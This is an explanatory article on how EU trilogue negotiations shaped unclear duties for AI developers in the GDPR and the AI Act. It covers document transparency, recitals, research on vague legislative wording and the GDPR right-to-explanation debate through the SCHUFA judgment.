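# How negotiated EU laws leave duties on AI developers unclear, and who decides what they mean

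## How EU laws are negotiated and what makes a duty unclear

Two European Union laws most directly affect companies that develop artificial intelligence. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, including data used to train models. The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) governs AI models and the systems that companies build from them. Both are regulations, so they apply in every member state without a national law to implement them. Both also contain duties that a developer cannot carry out from the text alone, such as taking "appropriate" measures or testing a model with tools that reflect the "state of the art". These duties are open-textured, meaning that someone has to decide what the key term requires before anyone can tell whether a developer has complied.

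The European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission negotiated the wording of both laws in trilogues, which are informal, closed meetings. Much of the missing detail has since come, or has yet to come, from the Commission, regulators, standards bodies and courts.

### The two laws

The Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in December 2015, and the regulation has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over data about them and requires anyone who processes such data to have a legal basis, such as consent. National data protection authorities enforce it. They can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for the most serious breaches. The negotiators finished before large language models came into use, and the term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the text.

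The AI Act began as a Commission proposal of 21 April 2021 and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties fall mainly on the provider, the person or company that develops a model or system, or has it developed, and first makes it available in the EU under its own name. The duties start in stages. Bans on certain uses have applied since 2 February 2025. Providers of general-purpose AI models, which competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, as large language models do, have had duties since 2 August 2025. They have extra duties if the model poses systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026.

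The strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, do not apply yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but a Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### From proposal to law

Both laws went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal, then Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, which represents the national governments, must adopt an identical text. They have up to three readings to do so but rarely need more than one. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports that 86% of laws passed at first reading in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, compared with 28% in 1999–2004 according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the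 ordinary legislative procedure*. The institutions now usually settle the text before the formal votes, in meetings that the treaties do not provide for.

Each side first works out its own position. In Parliament, a committee does most of this work. One member, the rapporteur, drafts a report, the committee amends it and votes, and the result becomes the negotiating mandate unless the full chamber objects. In 2019–2024, members challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates and lost every time. In the Council, officials from the national governments go through the proposal in working groups until enough governments can support a common text.

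The slow part is settling the Council's and Parliament's positions before the trilogues. *The Corridors of Power in Brussels* (Egendal, 2025) gives a timeline for the AI Act in which the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023, almost 26 months after the proposal. The trilogues then took less than six months.

A trilogue is a meeting of small delegations. The rapporteur leads for Parliament, with the committee chair and "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency speaks for all the governments. The Commission is formally a go-between, but Egendal argues that it is better seen as a negotiator, and Del Monte cites an expert who found it actively defending its original draft. Its role in the negotiations matters because it also publishes guidance on what the law means once it is in force.

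The negotiators work from one table, the four-column document. The first column holds the Commission's proposal, the second Parliament's position, the third the Council's, and the fourth the compromise so far. Everything in the fourth column stays provisional, on the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed. A negotiator can therefore give way on one row in order to win another, a hundred pages further on. (Whether trading of this kind makes the wording vaguer is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

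Staff of the three institutions write most of the compromise text. They meet between the political meetings to settle the rows they can and prepare the rest for the politicians. The European Parliament observed that these technical meetings became much more frequent in 2019–2024, partly because files had grown more complex. Egendal found no available record of them, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a given law the staff settled.

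Over that term the institutions held 973 trilogues and adopted 415 laws. Of those laws, 118 had no trilogue, and many of these were urgent measures on Brexit, the pandemic or Ukraine. Excluding those 118, Egendal puts the average at 3.3 trilogues per law. The AI Act took five, the last from 6 to 8 December 2023.

The agreement that negotiators announce at the end is provisional. Staff then meet again to complete the text, and lawyer-linguists check the drafting and make the language versions consistent. Egendal, who interviewed negotiators and did fieldwork inside Parliament, concludes that substantive negotiation continues at staff level after the deal. The AI Act timeline includes further technical meetings in January 2024.

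The formal votes come last. Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. (The GDPR deal went to Parliament for a second reading, because Parliament had finished its first in March 2014, before the trilogues.) Members of Parliament may still table amendments, but any amendment that passes reopens negotiations with the Council, and few members want that. Governments are less predictable. The European Parliament lists several deals from the end of the 2019–2024 term, including one on platform workers, that did not get the necessary majority in the Council, so the negotiators had to bargain again.

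### What the public can see

The Commission's proposal and Parliament's mandate are public, and the Council has committed to publishing its own mandate. But the institutions negotiate in private, and Egendal doubts that anyone takes official minutes. The four-column document is therefore the best written record of how a phrase came about. For years the institutions kept its fourth column confidential while negotiations were under way.

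The leading judgment on that practice is *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), from the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. Emilio De Capitani, a former secretary of Parliament's civil liberties committee, had asked in 2015 for the tables from ongoing trilogues on justice and data protection. Parliament found seven tables, released five in full, and withheld the fourth column of the other two, which concerned a law on the EU police agency Europol. It argued that disclosure would put the negotiators under public pressure, make the Council presidency warier of sharing information, and give a false picture of positions that could still change.

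The General Court rejected all these arguments. Parliament and the Council mostly adopt what a trilogue produces without substantial amendment, so the judges treated trilogues as a decisive stage of law-making and the tables as legislative documents. They saw no evidence of pressure beyond what any legislator who proposes an amendment should expect, and they thought the public could understand that a draft may change. They also rejected a general presumption of secrecy for the fourth column, so an institution that wants to withhold it must show a specific and reasonably foreseeable risk of serious harm to its decision-making.

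Trilogues are still hard to follow, partly because the De Capitani judgment is limited. It applies to documents that someone has requested, but it does not open the meetings, and institutions may still refuse requests in duly justified cases. Obtaining documents can also take longer than the negotiations themselves. De Capitani's case took nearly three years from request to judgment, while the average trilogue process, by his uncontested figure, lasted seven to twelve months. He won again in October 2025, against the Council, over three internal working papers. But El Harch explains in *Reasserting Transparency Standards in EU Legislative Procedures* that the court ruled inadmissible his complaint that the Council had not put documents in its public register.

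The recent amendment of the AI Act shows how this works in practice. Negotiators held trilogues on it on 28 April and 6 May 2026. In June, De Capitani (2026) asked Parliament for the documents from that spring's trilogues because neither institution had yet published them in its register. It was his 27th request of this kind since March 2023. On 6 July, three weeks before the amendment took effect, Parliament was still asking for more time. It then released the tables. The right of access did produce the documents, but too late for anyone to comment on a compromise while the negotiators could still change it. In a March resolution, *Public access to documents* (2026), the European Parliament itself deplored that the institutions leave many legislative documents unpublished, so citizens cannot know what to ask for.

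### Articles and recitals

An EU law has two main parts. The recitals come first and explain the reasons for the rules in numbered paragraphs. The articles contain the rules. The GDPR has 173 recitals and 99 articles, and the AI Act has 180 recitals and 113 articles.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify a departure from the articles. Judges use recitals to choose between possible meanings of an article, but cannot use them to create a duty that no article contains.

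Whether something is compulsory for a developer can depend on whether it appears in an article of the law or only in a recital. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, "as appropriate", but Article 55 does not. A provider that tests only in-house may have to defend that choice, but the AI Office cannot punish it on the basis of the recital alone. The long dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation also began with words that appear in a recital but not in the matching article.

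Negotiators can also use recitals for wording they could not agree to put in an article. One of the Europol tables in the General Court case has a note in its fourth column that "the amendment by the Parliament could possibly be reflected in a recital". A side that gives up its binding rule can still get its wording into the Official Journal, where lawyers can argue about what it means.

### Four kinds of unclarity

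People tend to call any difficult provision ambiguous. Four different problems go by that name, and it helps to keep them apart.

- Two competing readings: the words support two meanings and a reader has to choose. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people "the right not to be subject to" certain fully automated decisions, which could be a ban on such decisions or a right that each person must invoke.
- A vague threshold: the subject of the duty is clear, but the text does not fix how much is enough. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy.
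- A matter left out: no article contains a rule for the case. The AI Act's articles do not settle how heavily a company must modify someone else's general-purpose model before it becomes a provider itself.
- A matter expressly delegated: the legislature chose to have another body write or update the rule, and named that body. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and it empowers the Commission to change the number.

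These problems need different solutions. When a provision has two possible readings, one judgment can settle which is right, as the Court of Justice did in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023) when it read Article 22 of the GDPR as a ban in principle. A judgment on a word like "appropriate" helps much less, because it decides whether one system was accurate enough and the next developer still has to guess. Technical standards, official guidance and a series of decisions therefore tend to define the thresholds. If the legislature left a matter out, someone has to stretch a neighbouring provision to cover it or go back to Parliament and the Council for a new rule. Delegating a decision to another body is hardly a drafting fault, but a developer may be just as uncertain until that body acts.

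### Who can add the detail

| Instrument | Who writes it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| Amending law | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Yes |
| Delegated act | Commission; Parliament or Council can veto it | Yes |
| Implementing act | Commission, with a committee of national officials | Yes |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | No, but following it brings a presumption of conformity with the duty it covers |
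| Code of practice (AI Act) | Independent experts, in a process the AI Office runs | No; providers choose whether to sign |
| Commission guidelines | Commission | No |
| Guidelines under the GDPR | European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together | No |
| Decision in a single case | National authority, or the Commission for general-purpose models | Yes, for the company concerned, unless a court annuls it |
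| Judgment on interpretation | Court of Justice | Yes, for all courts and authorities |

In trilogues, the institutions also argue over whether a law should provide for delegated or implementing acts. A delegated act supplements or amends minor parts of a law, and Parliament can block it. An implementing act sets uniform conditions for applying the law; national officials vote on the draft, and Parliament has no veto. Parliament complained that in several difficult negotiations between 2019 and 2024, the Council and the Commission favoured implementing acts where Parliament believed the law called for delegated acts.

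## Does political bargaining cause vague wording?

Vague wording in EU laws is often blamed on political bargaining, and bargaining surely causes some of it. When Parliament wants one rule and the Council another, negotiators can choose words that both accept and postpone the argument. But some of the most troublesome words in the GDPR and the AI Act were in the text before the trilogues began, and studies of how disagreement affects the wording of EU laws have produced conflicting results.

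### The law as an incomplete contract

The explanation treats a law as an incomplete contract. Two companies may agree on delivery "within a reasonable time" because they cannot settle on a number of days and want to start trading. If they later disagree about whether a delivery was late, a judge has to decide what was reasonable. In legislation, the parties are the institutions negotiating the law, and a regulator or court later decides what the vague wording means. *Laws as blades* (2025), a framework for comparing the design of laws, uses the term "dilution" for wording left open to interpretation when legislators struggle to agree.

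Applied to trilogues, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The institutions disagree about what a rule should require.
2. Failing to agree would cost each of them more than accepting an imperfect text.
3. A vague word lets each side accept the text, because each can hope for a reading it likes.
4. Disagreement therefore makes vague wording more likely, and the dispute passes to whoever applies the law.

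A disagreement between the institutions, such as the one in 2023 over general-purpose models, explains a vague phrase only if it was about that phrase. Almost all EU acts start in the Commission, as Robinson (2008) explains in *Drafting of EU Acts*, and vague words can start there too. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act already required high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". The GDPR's duty to protect personal data with "appropriate" security measures, taking account of the "state of the art", comes from the 1995 data protection directive that the GDPR replaced. The negotiators did not invent these words in the trilogues, though they may have had political reasons for keeping them.

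But politics can affect a draft before formal negotiations begin. *The institutional and political roots of complex policies* (Hurka, 2022) analysed 1,771 legislative proposals that the Commission had issued since 1994. The Commission wrote in more complex language when more actors could later block or amend the proposal, and when the commissioners were more divided and leaned further to one side politically. So a phrase in the Commission's column of the negotiating table may already be a compromise, either among commissioners or with opponents they expect to face.

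Negotiators usually have a lot to lose if talks fail. By the time the trilogues start, each side has spent months or years on its position. The AI Act negotiators also had a European election coming in June 2024. But a new Parliament can take up an unfinished file, so failure usually delays a law rather than ending it. Governments sometimes accept that delay, as they did with the platform work deal.

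The premise about vague words is the weakest, because whether a side accepts a vague word depends on who it thinks will interpret it, and how. Parliament may expect the Court of Justice to favour individuals' rights, while a government expects its own regulator to be lenient. Both can agree to the same word if each expects a favourable interpretation. A side that expects an unfavourable one has a good reason to insist on precise wording. For general-purpose models, the main interpreter is the Commission, which Parliament and the governments already knew from the trilogues.

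Negotiators can also settle a dispute by splitting the difference on a number, writing an exception, moving a sentence to a recital or letting the Commission decide later. If they trade rows of the table, each side can get its own precise wording where it matters most, and the package may be clearer than if they had compromised on every row. *Laws as blades* treats vague language, exceptions and delegated decisions as three separate forms of imprecision. A theory that predicts compromise does not by itself predict what form the compromise will take.

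Legislative drafters also disagree about this. Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 staff members who draft legislation in the US Congress. Some said that they leave language ambiguous when they cannot reach agreement, but others described the opposite. One said that "the political sensitivity of an issue drives the legislative branch to more specificity", and another that drafters can be less precise where there is more consensus. These are individual comments from a different legislature, but the reasoning readily applies to the EU, because people who do not trust each other, or the agency that will apply the law, want more of the deal in writing.

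### Who inherits the dispute

If negotiators handle disagreements by leaving decisions to others, contested laws should give more discretion to the bodies that apply them. Thomson and Torenvlied (2010), in *Information, Commitment and Consensus*, tested this on 86 EU laws. They measured discretion as the share of each law's major provisions that left choices to national governments or the Commission. Conflict in the Council was associated with more discretion for governments, but only where the law required unanimity. They found no evidence that conflict led to more discretion for the Commission.

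Franchino (2007), in *The Powers of the Union*, used five decades of data and came to a different view of the Commission. When ministers disagree, some have an incentive to limit national discretion and rely more on the Commission, because they do not want other governments to apply the law in their own way. Majority voting makes this easier, and Parliament also systematically tries to limit national discretion. The GDPR and the AI Act both needed only a qualified majority in the Council, so Franchino's mechanism fits them better than the one Thomson and Torenvlied found under unanimity.

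Neither work counts vague words, though, and a law can give governments discretion while setting clear limits on it. For example, the GDPR sets 16 as the age at which children can consent to online services using their data, but lets each member state lower it to no less than 13.

### Other reasons to write vaguely

Legislators may choose a broad term because a law will apply to circumstances that nobody could foresee. The Congressional Research Service (2018) notes that general wording in statutes is often intentional for this reason. A speed limit of 100 km/h is easy to apply, but a duty to drive safely also covers fog, ice and vehicles that did not exist when the legislature passed it. The case for broad wording is strong in AI. If the Commission had listed required tests when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, the list would have predated ChatGPT by 19 months.

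Laws can also leave room for later choices without using vague words. The AI Act sets a precise threshold of 10²⁵ operations but lets the Commission change it, and rules can fix a result while letting companies choose the method. Herrebosch (2026), in *Is Goal-based Regulation Less Clear Than Rules of Conduct*, compared such goal-based rules with rules that prescribe behaviour, using a language model to help find vague and indefinite terms in 601 provisions of Flemish welfare and environmental law. The two approaches did not differ significantly in precision overall, but individual goal-based provisions contained more indefinite terms. Herrebosch concludes that precision depends more on a provision's content than on the general approach, so letting companies choose the method does not necessarily make a rule less clear.

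Legislators also leave wording vague when they would write a precise rule but don't know what it should be. Thomson and Torenvlied found some evidence that legislators give the Commission more discretion when a law requires more specialised information, and Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie*, also points to policy complexity as a driver of delegation. The congressional survey fits this pattern. Of the drafters surveyed, 99% said that they intend agencies to fill gaps about the details of implementation, and 93% said the same of matters within an agency's expertise, but only 28% said it of major policy questions. This counts against the idea that legislators willingly hand over their biggest disputes, although people may describe their intentions more favourably than they behave, and one respondent admitted that "sometimes you have to punt".

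Haste is the explanation with the least systematic evidence. The AI Act trilogues moved quickly, and tired negotiators can easily leave out a case or use two terms for the same thing. But haste does little to explain a word like "appropriate", which the Commission had plenty of time to reconsider before it published its proposal. The GDPR is also full of open terms, though its negotiators took almost four years to get from proposal to deal.

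The four-column document can help distinguish these explanations. If Parliament's column contains one precise rule, the Council's column contains a conflicting one, and the compromise column contains a looser phrase that neither side had proposed, that is good evidence that the wording hides an unresolved dispute. If the same loose phrase appears in all the columns, the institutions probably agreed to leave the matter open, either because they wanted flexibility or because they did not know what to write. The table alone cannot show which motive applied, and it reveals little about any disputes inside the Commission.

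### Counting vague words

To test the bargaining explanation across hundreds of laws, researchers need a way to measure vagueness, but human readers are unreliable at this. In *Identifying open-texture in regulations using LLMs*, Guitton and colleagues (2025) had two language models look for open-textured terms in the GDPR and asked 12 annotators to assess the output. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.84 and Llama 2 scored 0.67 on the F1 measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed terms and terms wrongly flagged. But the annotators agreed poorly about which terms were open-textured, so even a perfect score would be hard to interpret.

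An earlier experiment also found low agreement. Twenty law students at Maastricht University worked in pairs to mark the open-textured words in four European legal texts, including the GDPR. Agreement within pairs averaged only 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The average rose to 0.70 after each student saw their partner's list and could accept or reject its entries. Apparently, people can see why a word is open-textured once someone points it out, but they do not pick out the same words unprompted.

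Open-textured words appear in 48% of the GDPR's clauses if both partners must have originally listed a word for it to count, and in 74.8% if one partner's listing is enough. A company's lawyers would be wise to prefer the higher figure, because one opponent can start a dispute over a word.

Most large studies avoid the problem by having a computer count the words on a fixed list or the matches to a grammatical rule. This gives the same result every time, but the result depends heavily on which words or rule the researchers chose.

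*Muddying the Waters*, by Yordanova, Ershova and Khokhlova, comes closest to testing the bargaining explanation directly. They argue that disagreement within and between the institutions leads legislators to obscure details so that a compromise can pass. They say politicisation is a second cause, because legislators who are under public scrutiny prefer flexible and less stringent wording that lowers the risk of an electoral backlash. Their data cover proposals that the institutions introduced and adopted between 2009 and 2024. In their conference abstract, they describe both causes as the main drivers of strategic vagueness but give no estimates, so readers cannot tell from it how large either effect is or how firmly the data support it.

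The evidence is clearer on the role of public opinion. *Just to be clear*, by Khokhlova, Yordanova and Ershova, used a word list to measure the vagueness of Parliament's negotiating positions from 2009 to 2019 and compared it with data from the Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey. The results supported the expectation that Parliament would propose less concrete changes to the Commission's text when citizens were divided over European integration in the policy area. So some vague wording does have political causes. But these positions predate the bargaining with the Council, so the finding supports the claim about public opinion much more than the claim about trilogues.

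Vannoni's *The Devil is in the Detail* seems to find that political bargaining is associated with clearer wording. It covers all EU secondary legislation from 1993 to 2024, meaning the laws and other acts that the EU institutions adopt under the treaties. Acts contained less syntactic ambiguity when their makers had more divergent preferences, and also when Parliament was involved. If bargaining generally made texts less clear, both kinds of acts should have contained more ambiguity.

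The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because syntactic ambiguity and vagueness are different. In the invented rule "Providers must test models and systems released after 2025", every word is reasonably precise, but the date could apply to the systems alone or to the models as well. A drafter can remove this syntactic ambiguity by moving a few words. "Providers must test models adequately" has only one grammatical reading, but "adequately" sets a vague threshold that careful editing cannot fix.

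Both findings could therefore be true of the same law. Negotiators who distrust each other have good reason to check what each clause applies to, and Parliament's involvement brings in more lawyers to check it. The negotiators can still settle on "adequately" when they cannot agree on how many tests to require. Vannoni's result is good evidence against the broad complaint that political conflict produces badly drafted laws, but it does not settle the narrower claim that it produces vague thresholds.

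By complexity, Hurka means the conditions, exceptions and special cases that a compromise needs to satisfy everyone. Judging by his result, a divided Commission seems to deal with disagreement at least partly by adding such detail. A developer can comply with ten precise exceptions more easily than with one vague standard, though the exceptions may be tedious.

Comparing whole laws also makes it hard to isolate the effect of bargaining. The laws that institutions fight over tend to concern new or difficult subjects, such as AI, where ignorance and a wish for flexibility would produce vague wording anyway. A better test would compare individual provisions, to see whether the final wording is vaguer than both mandates where Parliament and the Council disagreed most. The negotiating tables contain the material for such a study, but researchers would have to request them and may have to wait.

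### Do people comply less with vague laws?

Whatever its cause, vague wording might matter little if everyone complied anyway. The best quantitative evidence on compliance comes from directives, which set goals that each member state must transpose, or write into national law, by a deadline. *Quality of legislation and compliance* (Osnabrügge and Vannoni, 2024) covers 21 directives from 1999 to 2003, when the EU had 15 members, on subjects ranging from electronic commerce to honey and laying hens. Law graduates from the member states had read the national laws and recorded whether each country had transposed all the goals correctly and on time. The countries had done so in 65% of the 299 cases.

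A directive's vagueness score is the percentage of its words that appear on a list of vague terms minus the percentage that appear on a list of concrete terms. Scores ranged from 0 to 4.6, with an average of 1.9. A one-point increase lowered the probability of correct and timely transposition by 8 percentage points. Moving from a fairly clear directive (the 20th percentile) to a fairly vague one (the 80th) lowered it by 11 points. King's College London's *Research finds clarity is key to ensuring legislation is implemented* (2024) reports that 80% of member states complied with the least vague directives and 45% with the vaguest.

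The result held after controlling for the length of the text, the capacity of national administrations, the discretion that a directive gave them and how much each government disliked the outcome. It was no stronger among governments that had opposed the directive, which suggests that they were not simply using vague wording as an excuse. It also held among the ten least controversial directives, so some texts were vaguer than others and fared worse even when there was little conflict. However, all the variation in vagueness comes from only 21 texts.

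The word list is also poorly suited to measuring the vagueness that troubles AI developers. The appendix to Osnabrügge and Vannoni shows that the most frequent "vague" words in the directives were "or" and "may", and the most frequent "concrete" word was "necessary". "May" often just gives someone permission, while a duty to take "necessary" measures can be as open-ended as any in EU law. One of their examples of a very concrete sentence requires a technical file to contain certain documents "where appropriate". Its score is exactly four concrete words in 28, so "appropriate" did not affect the score. A law telling developers to take all necessary and appropriate measures could therefore be rated as very clear.

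Even with a perfect measure, findings about governments that transpose directives would not necessarily apply to companies that obey regulations. The GDPR and the AI Act apply directly, so they mostly do not need transposition, the step that Osnabrügge and Vannoni studied. Governments and companies also face different incentives. If a government transposes a directive badly, the Commission sends a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion before it goes to court, which gives the government time to correct its law. A company that misjudges a vague duty may face a fine for what it has already done. Some companies will respond by doing more than the law requires or by keeping a product out of the EU, and others will choose the least expensive interpretation they can defend. We cannot learn from the study of directives which response is more common.

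Vague wording in a directive may also be there to let governments adapt a rule to their own legal systems. In the laws that Thomson and Torenvlied studied, an average of 18% of the major provisions in directives gave discretion to member states, compared with 5% in other types of EU law. In a regulation, the company is often the first to interpret an open term. Lanamäki, Viljanen and colleagues use the AI Act to describe how organisations have to plan for compliance while they are still uncertain what it involves.

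Researchers would also find it much harder to measure whether companies comply. The law graduates could compare a directive with a national statute and note what was missing. But to record whether a developer has achieved an "appropriate" level of accuracy, researchers would first have to decide what level is appropriate, which the law does not specify.

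## The right to an explanation in the GDPR

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions show how long it can take to find out what an unclear duty requires. They cover cases such as software rejecting an online loan application without human review. In 2013 Parliament drafted a right to an explanation for people affected by such decisions. The final text of 2016 mentions an explanation only in a recital, and the Court of Justice did not settle whether companies owe one until February 2025.

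### What the text requires

Article 22 applies when a company makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision affects the person legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the company relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) obliges it to provide safeguards, including "at least" the rights to obtain human intervention, to express a point of view and to contest the decision. Article 22(3) does not list a right to an explanation, but Recital 71 has almost the same list and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

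Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether the company makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If it does, they are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to information about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions for them. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide the same information without being asked, around the time they obtain the data.

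These words could require the company to explain how its system works in general, or why it rejected this applicant. They also do not specify how much information is enough to be "meaningful".

### How "explanation" ended up in a recital

The 1995 data protection directive already restricted automated decisions and gave people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved in any automatic processing". The Commission's 2012 proposal kept the restriction, in what was then Article 20, but did not mention an explanation. Parliament's compromise text of 16 October 2013, *COMP Article 20*, added a reference to one in the article itself.

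The Council moved the right to an explanation into a recital. *Why a right to explanation of automated decision-making does not exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) quotes a Council draft from December 2014 whose article on automated decisions has the three safeguards of today's Article 22(3) but no right to an explanation. The negotiating table for the trilogues, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2015), shows that the Council's version of the matching recital, then number 58, includes a right "to get an explanation", while the Commission's and Parliament's versions do not.

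| Version | Safeguards in the article | Safeguards in the recital |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2012 | "Suitable measures", such as human intervention | Specific information, human intervention |
| Parliament, 2013 | Human assessment, **an explanation** | Specific information, human assessment |
| Council, 2014–2015 | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting the decision | The same three, specific information, **an explanation** |
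| Final text, 2016 | Human intervention, expressing a view, contesting the decision | The same three, specific information, **an explanation** |

Parliament had put the explanation in a binding rule, and the Council had put it in a recital. The negotiators in the trilogues adopted the Council's arrangement rather than writing a new, vaguer phrase to cover the disagreement. The public copy of the table does not show what Parliament got in return, if anything, because the Council deleted the whole fourth column.

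Besides the explanation, Parliament lost a broader limit on automated decisions. Its draft would have prevented companies from basing significant decisions "solely or predominantly" on automated processing, and required a human assessment each time. During the trilogues, ACCIS (2015), which represented credit agencies, argued against mandatory human assessment, saying it would lengthen waiting times or make it impossible to offer loans in shops. The final Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

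The move also made the wording ambiguous. In Parliament's draft, "such an assessment" referred to the human assessment that the same sentence required. The Council replaced that requirement with "human intervention" but kept the words "such an assessment". Recital 71 now describes only an automated evaluation, so what must be explained may have changed by accident. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, whose 2016 paper popularised the idea of a right to explanation, inserted "algorithmic" before "assessment" when they quoted the recital. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (2017), inserted "human" when they quoted Parliament's rejected proposal. If the assessment is the human one, a bank could explain what its employee thought on reviewing a file without explaining anything about the software.

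The drafts also differed on who should supply the missing detail. The Commission's proposal would have let it specify the "suitable measures" itself in delegated acts. Parliament's compromise text left them to guidelines from the European Data Protection Board. Article 22 as adopted gives the Commission no such power, so the detail had to come from non-binding guidance and the courts.

### The argument over individual decisions

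Goodman and Flaxman claimed that the GDPR would let people ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. According to Selbst and Powles, Goodman and Flaxman first based this claim on recital 71 and later on Articles 13 and 14, but did not work out the argument in detail. Wachter and colleagues set out to refute the claim.

Wachter and colleagues distinguish between explaining how a system functions and explaining a specific decision. A credit agency explains its system when it tells people what types of data it considers and what lenders use the scores for. It explains a specific decision when it tells an applicant her own score, which of her data it considered and how much weight each item had. A company can describe its system at any time, but can only give the reasons for a decision once it has made it. They argue as follows:

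1. Article 22(3) does not list an explanation, and a recital cannot create a duty that the article lacks.
2. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide information when they obtain data, which is before they make a decision. The information can therefore only describe the system.
3. Article 15(1)(h) uses the same words as Articles 13 and 14, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" looks to the future. It therefore covers only the system too.
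4. So no article gives people a right to an explanation of a specific decision.

Wachter and colleagues think that people instead have a limited "right to be informed" about the system. Because the recital and Article 22 are otherwise so similar, they also think that the negotiators left the explanation out of the article on purpose. They argue that it would be unfair for authorities to fine companies for breaching a duty that nobody had clearly established. But they accept that courts could later interpret the "suitable measures" that Article 22(3) requires to include an explanation.

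Selbst and Powles agree that the right cannot come from Article 22 alone. They are less sure what the drafting history proves, since the negotiators rejected many proposals and may have thought that Articles 12 to 15 already covered explanations. They base their case on the word "meaningful". Information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, who probably has no technical training, and good enough for her to use her rights, for example to contest the decision or to judge whether she has a discrimination claim.

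Selbst and Powles also reject the distinction between systems and decisions. Most machine-learning models are deterministic once trained, so the same input always gives the same output. A company that can fully explain its model can therefore explain any decision by adding the applicant's data, even before the decision takes effect. People can use Article 15 at any time, so Selbst and Powles see no reason to limit it based on when companies must give notice under Articles 13 and 14.

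The point about determinism proves less than Selbst and Powles need. Someone with a complete copy of a large neural network can calculate what it will do with an application without knowing why. Neither side thinks that the GDPR requires a complete description. A lender could truthfully list 40 factors that its model considers, and a rejected applicant would not know which one led to her rejection. The real disagreement is over whether such a list is meaningful, and Selbst and Powles would say that it is not. The list may be enough if the purpose of Article 15(1)(h) is to let people see how companies use data, but if the purpose is to help them contest decisions, the information has to relate to their own case.

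Wachter and colleagues have the better argument on recital 71, and Selbst and Powles have the better one on Article 15. A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can only guess at the reasons for it. The argument about fines is serious, but it would apply to most of the broadly worded duties in the GDPR.

### The authorities' guidelines

The Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection authorities before the GDPR applied, gave the first official answer in its guidelines on automated decisions. It adopted the guidelines on 3 October 2017 and revised them on 6 February 2018.

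Both sides could quote the 2017 draft. Selbst and Powles found that the authorities had described Article 15 as implying general oversight, "rather than a right to an explanation of a particular decision". But the authorities also wrote that people can only challenge a decision if they fully understand how and on what basis the company made it. They gave examples of what companies should usually disclose, including the categories of data, their source, why they are relevant and how the company uses them to reach a decision.

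The draft was clearer about human involvement. Wachter and colleagues had suggested that a decision might fall outside Article 22 if an employee had even trivial involvement in it. The authorities disagreed. They wanted the involvement to be more than "a token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

In the revised guidelines, the authorities advised companies to find simple ways to tell people the rationale for a decision or the criteria behind it. They wrote that the GDPR does not necessarily require "a complex explanation of the algorithms used". This clarified what companies could leave out, but a company could still defend the narrower reading in court.

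### Who makes the decision?

The first case to reach the Court of Justice concerned the meaning of "decision", a word that had received much less attention than "explanation". In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, a lender had rejected a German woman's loan application after receiving a negative report from the credit agency SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her her data and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods in broad terms, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

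If SCHUFA was right, it did not have to explain the score under Article 15(1)(h) because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not explain the score because it generally did not have the information. The referring court in Wiesbaden called this a gap in legal protection, and the Court of Justice agreed.

The judges held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", so they relied on the broad wording of Article 22, the examples in recital 71 and the need to stop companies from getting around the rules. It also helped that, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused the loan in almost all cases when an applicant's score was low.

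The judgment also affected whether agencies may produce scores at all. Article 22 is a ban in principle, so an agency whose scores count as decisions needs one of the three exceptions to produce them. SCHUFA's best chance of qualifying for one was a German law on scoring. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this law was sufficient, since it regulated only the use of scores and not their production, and the Court of Justice left that question for the Wiesbaden court to decide.

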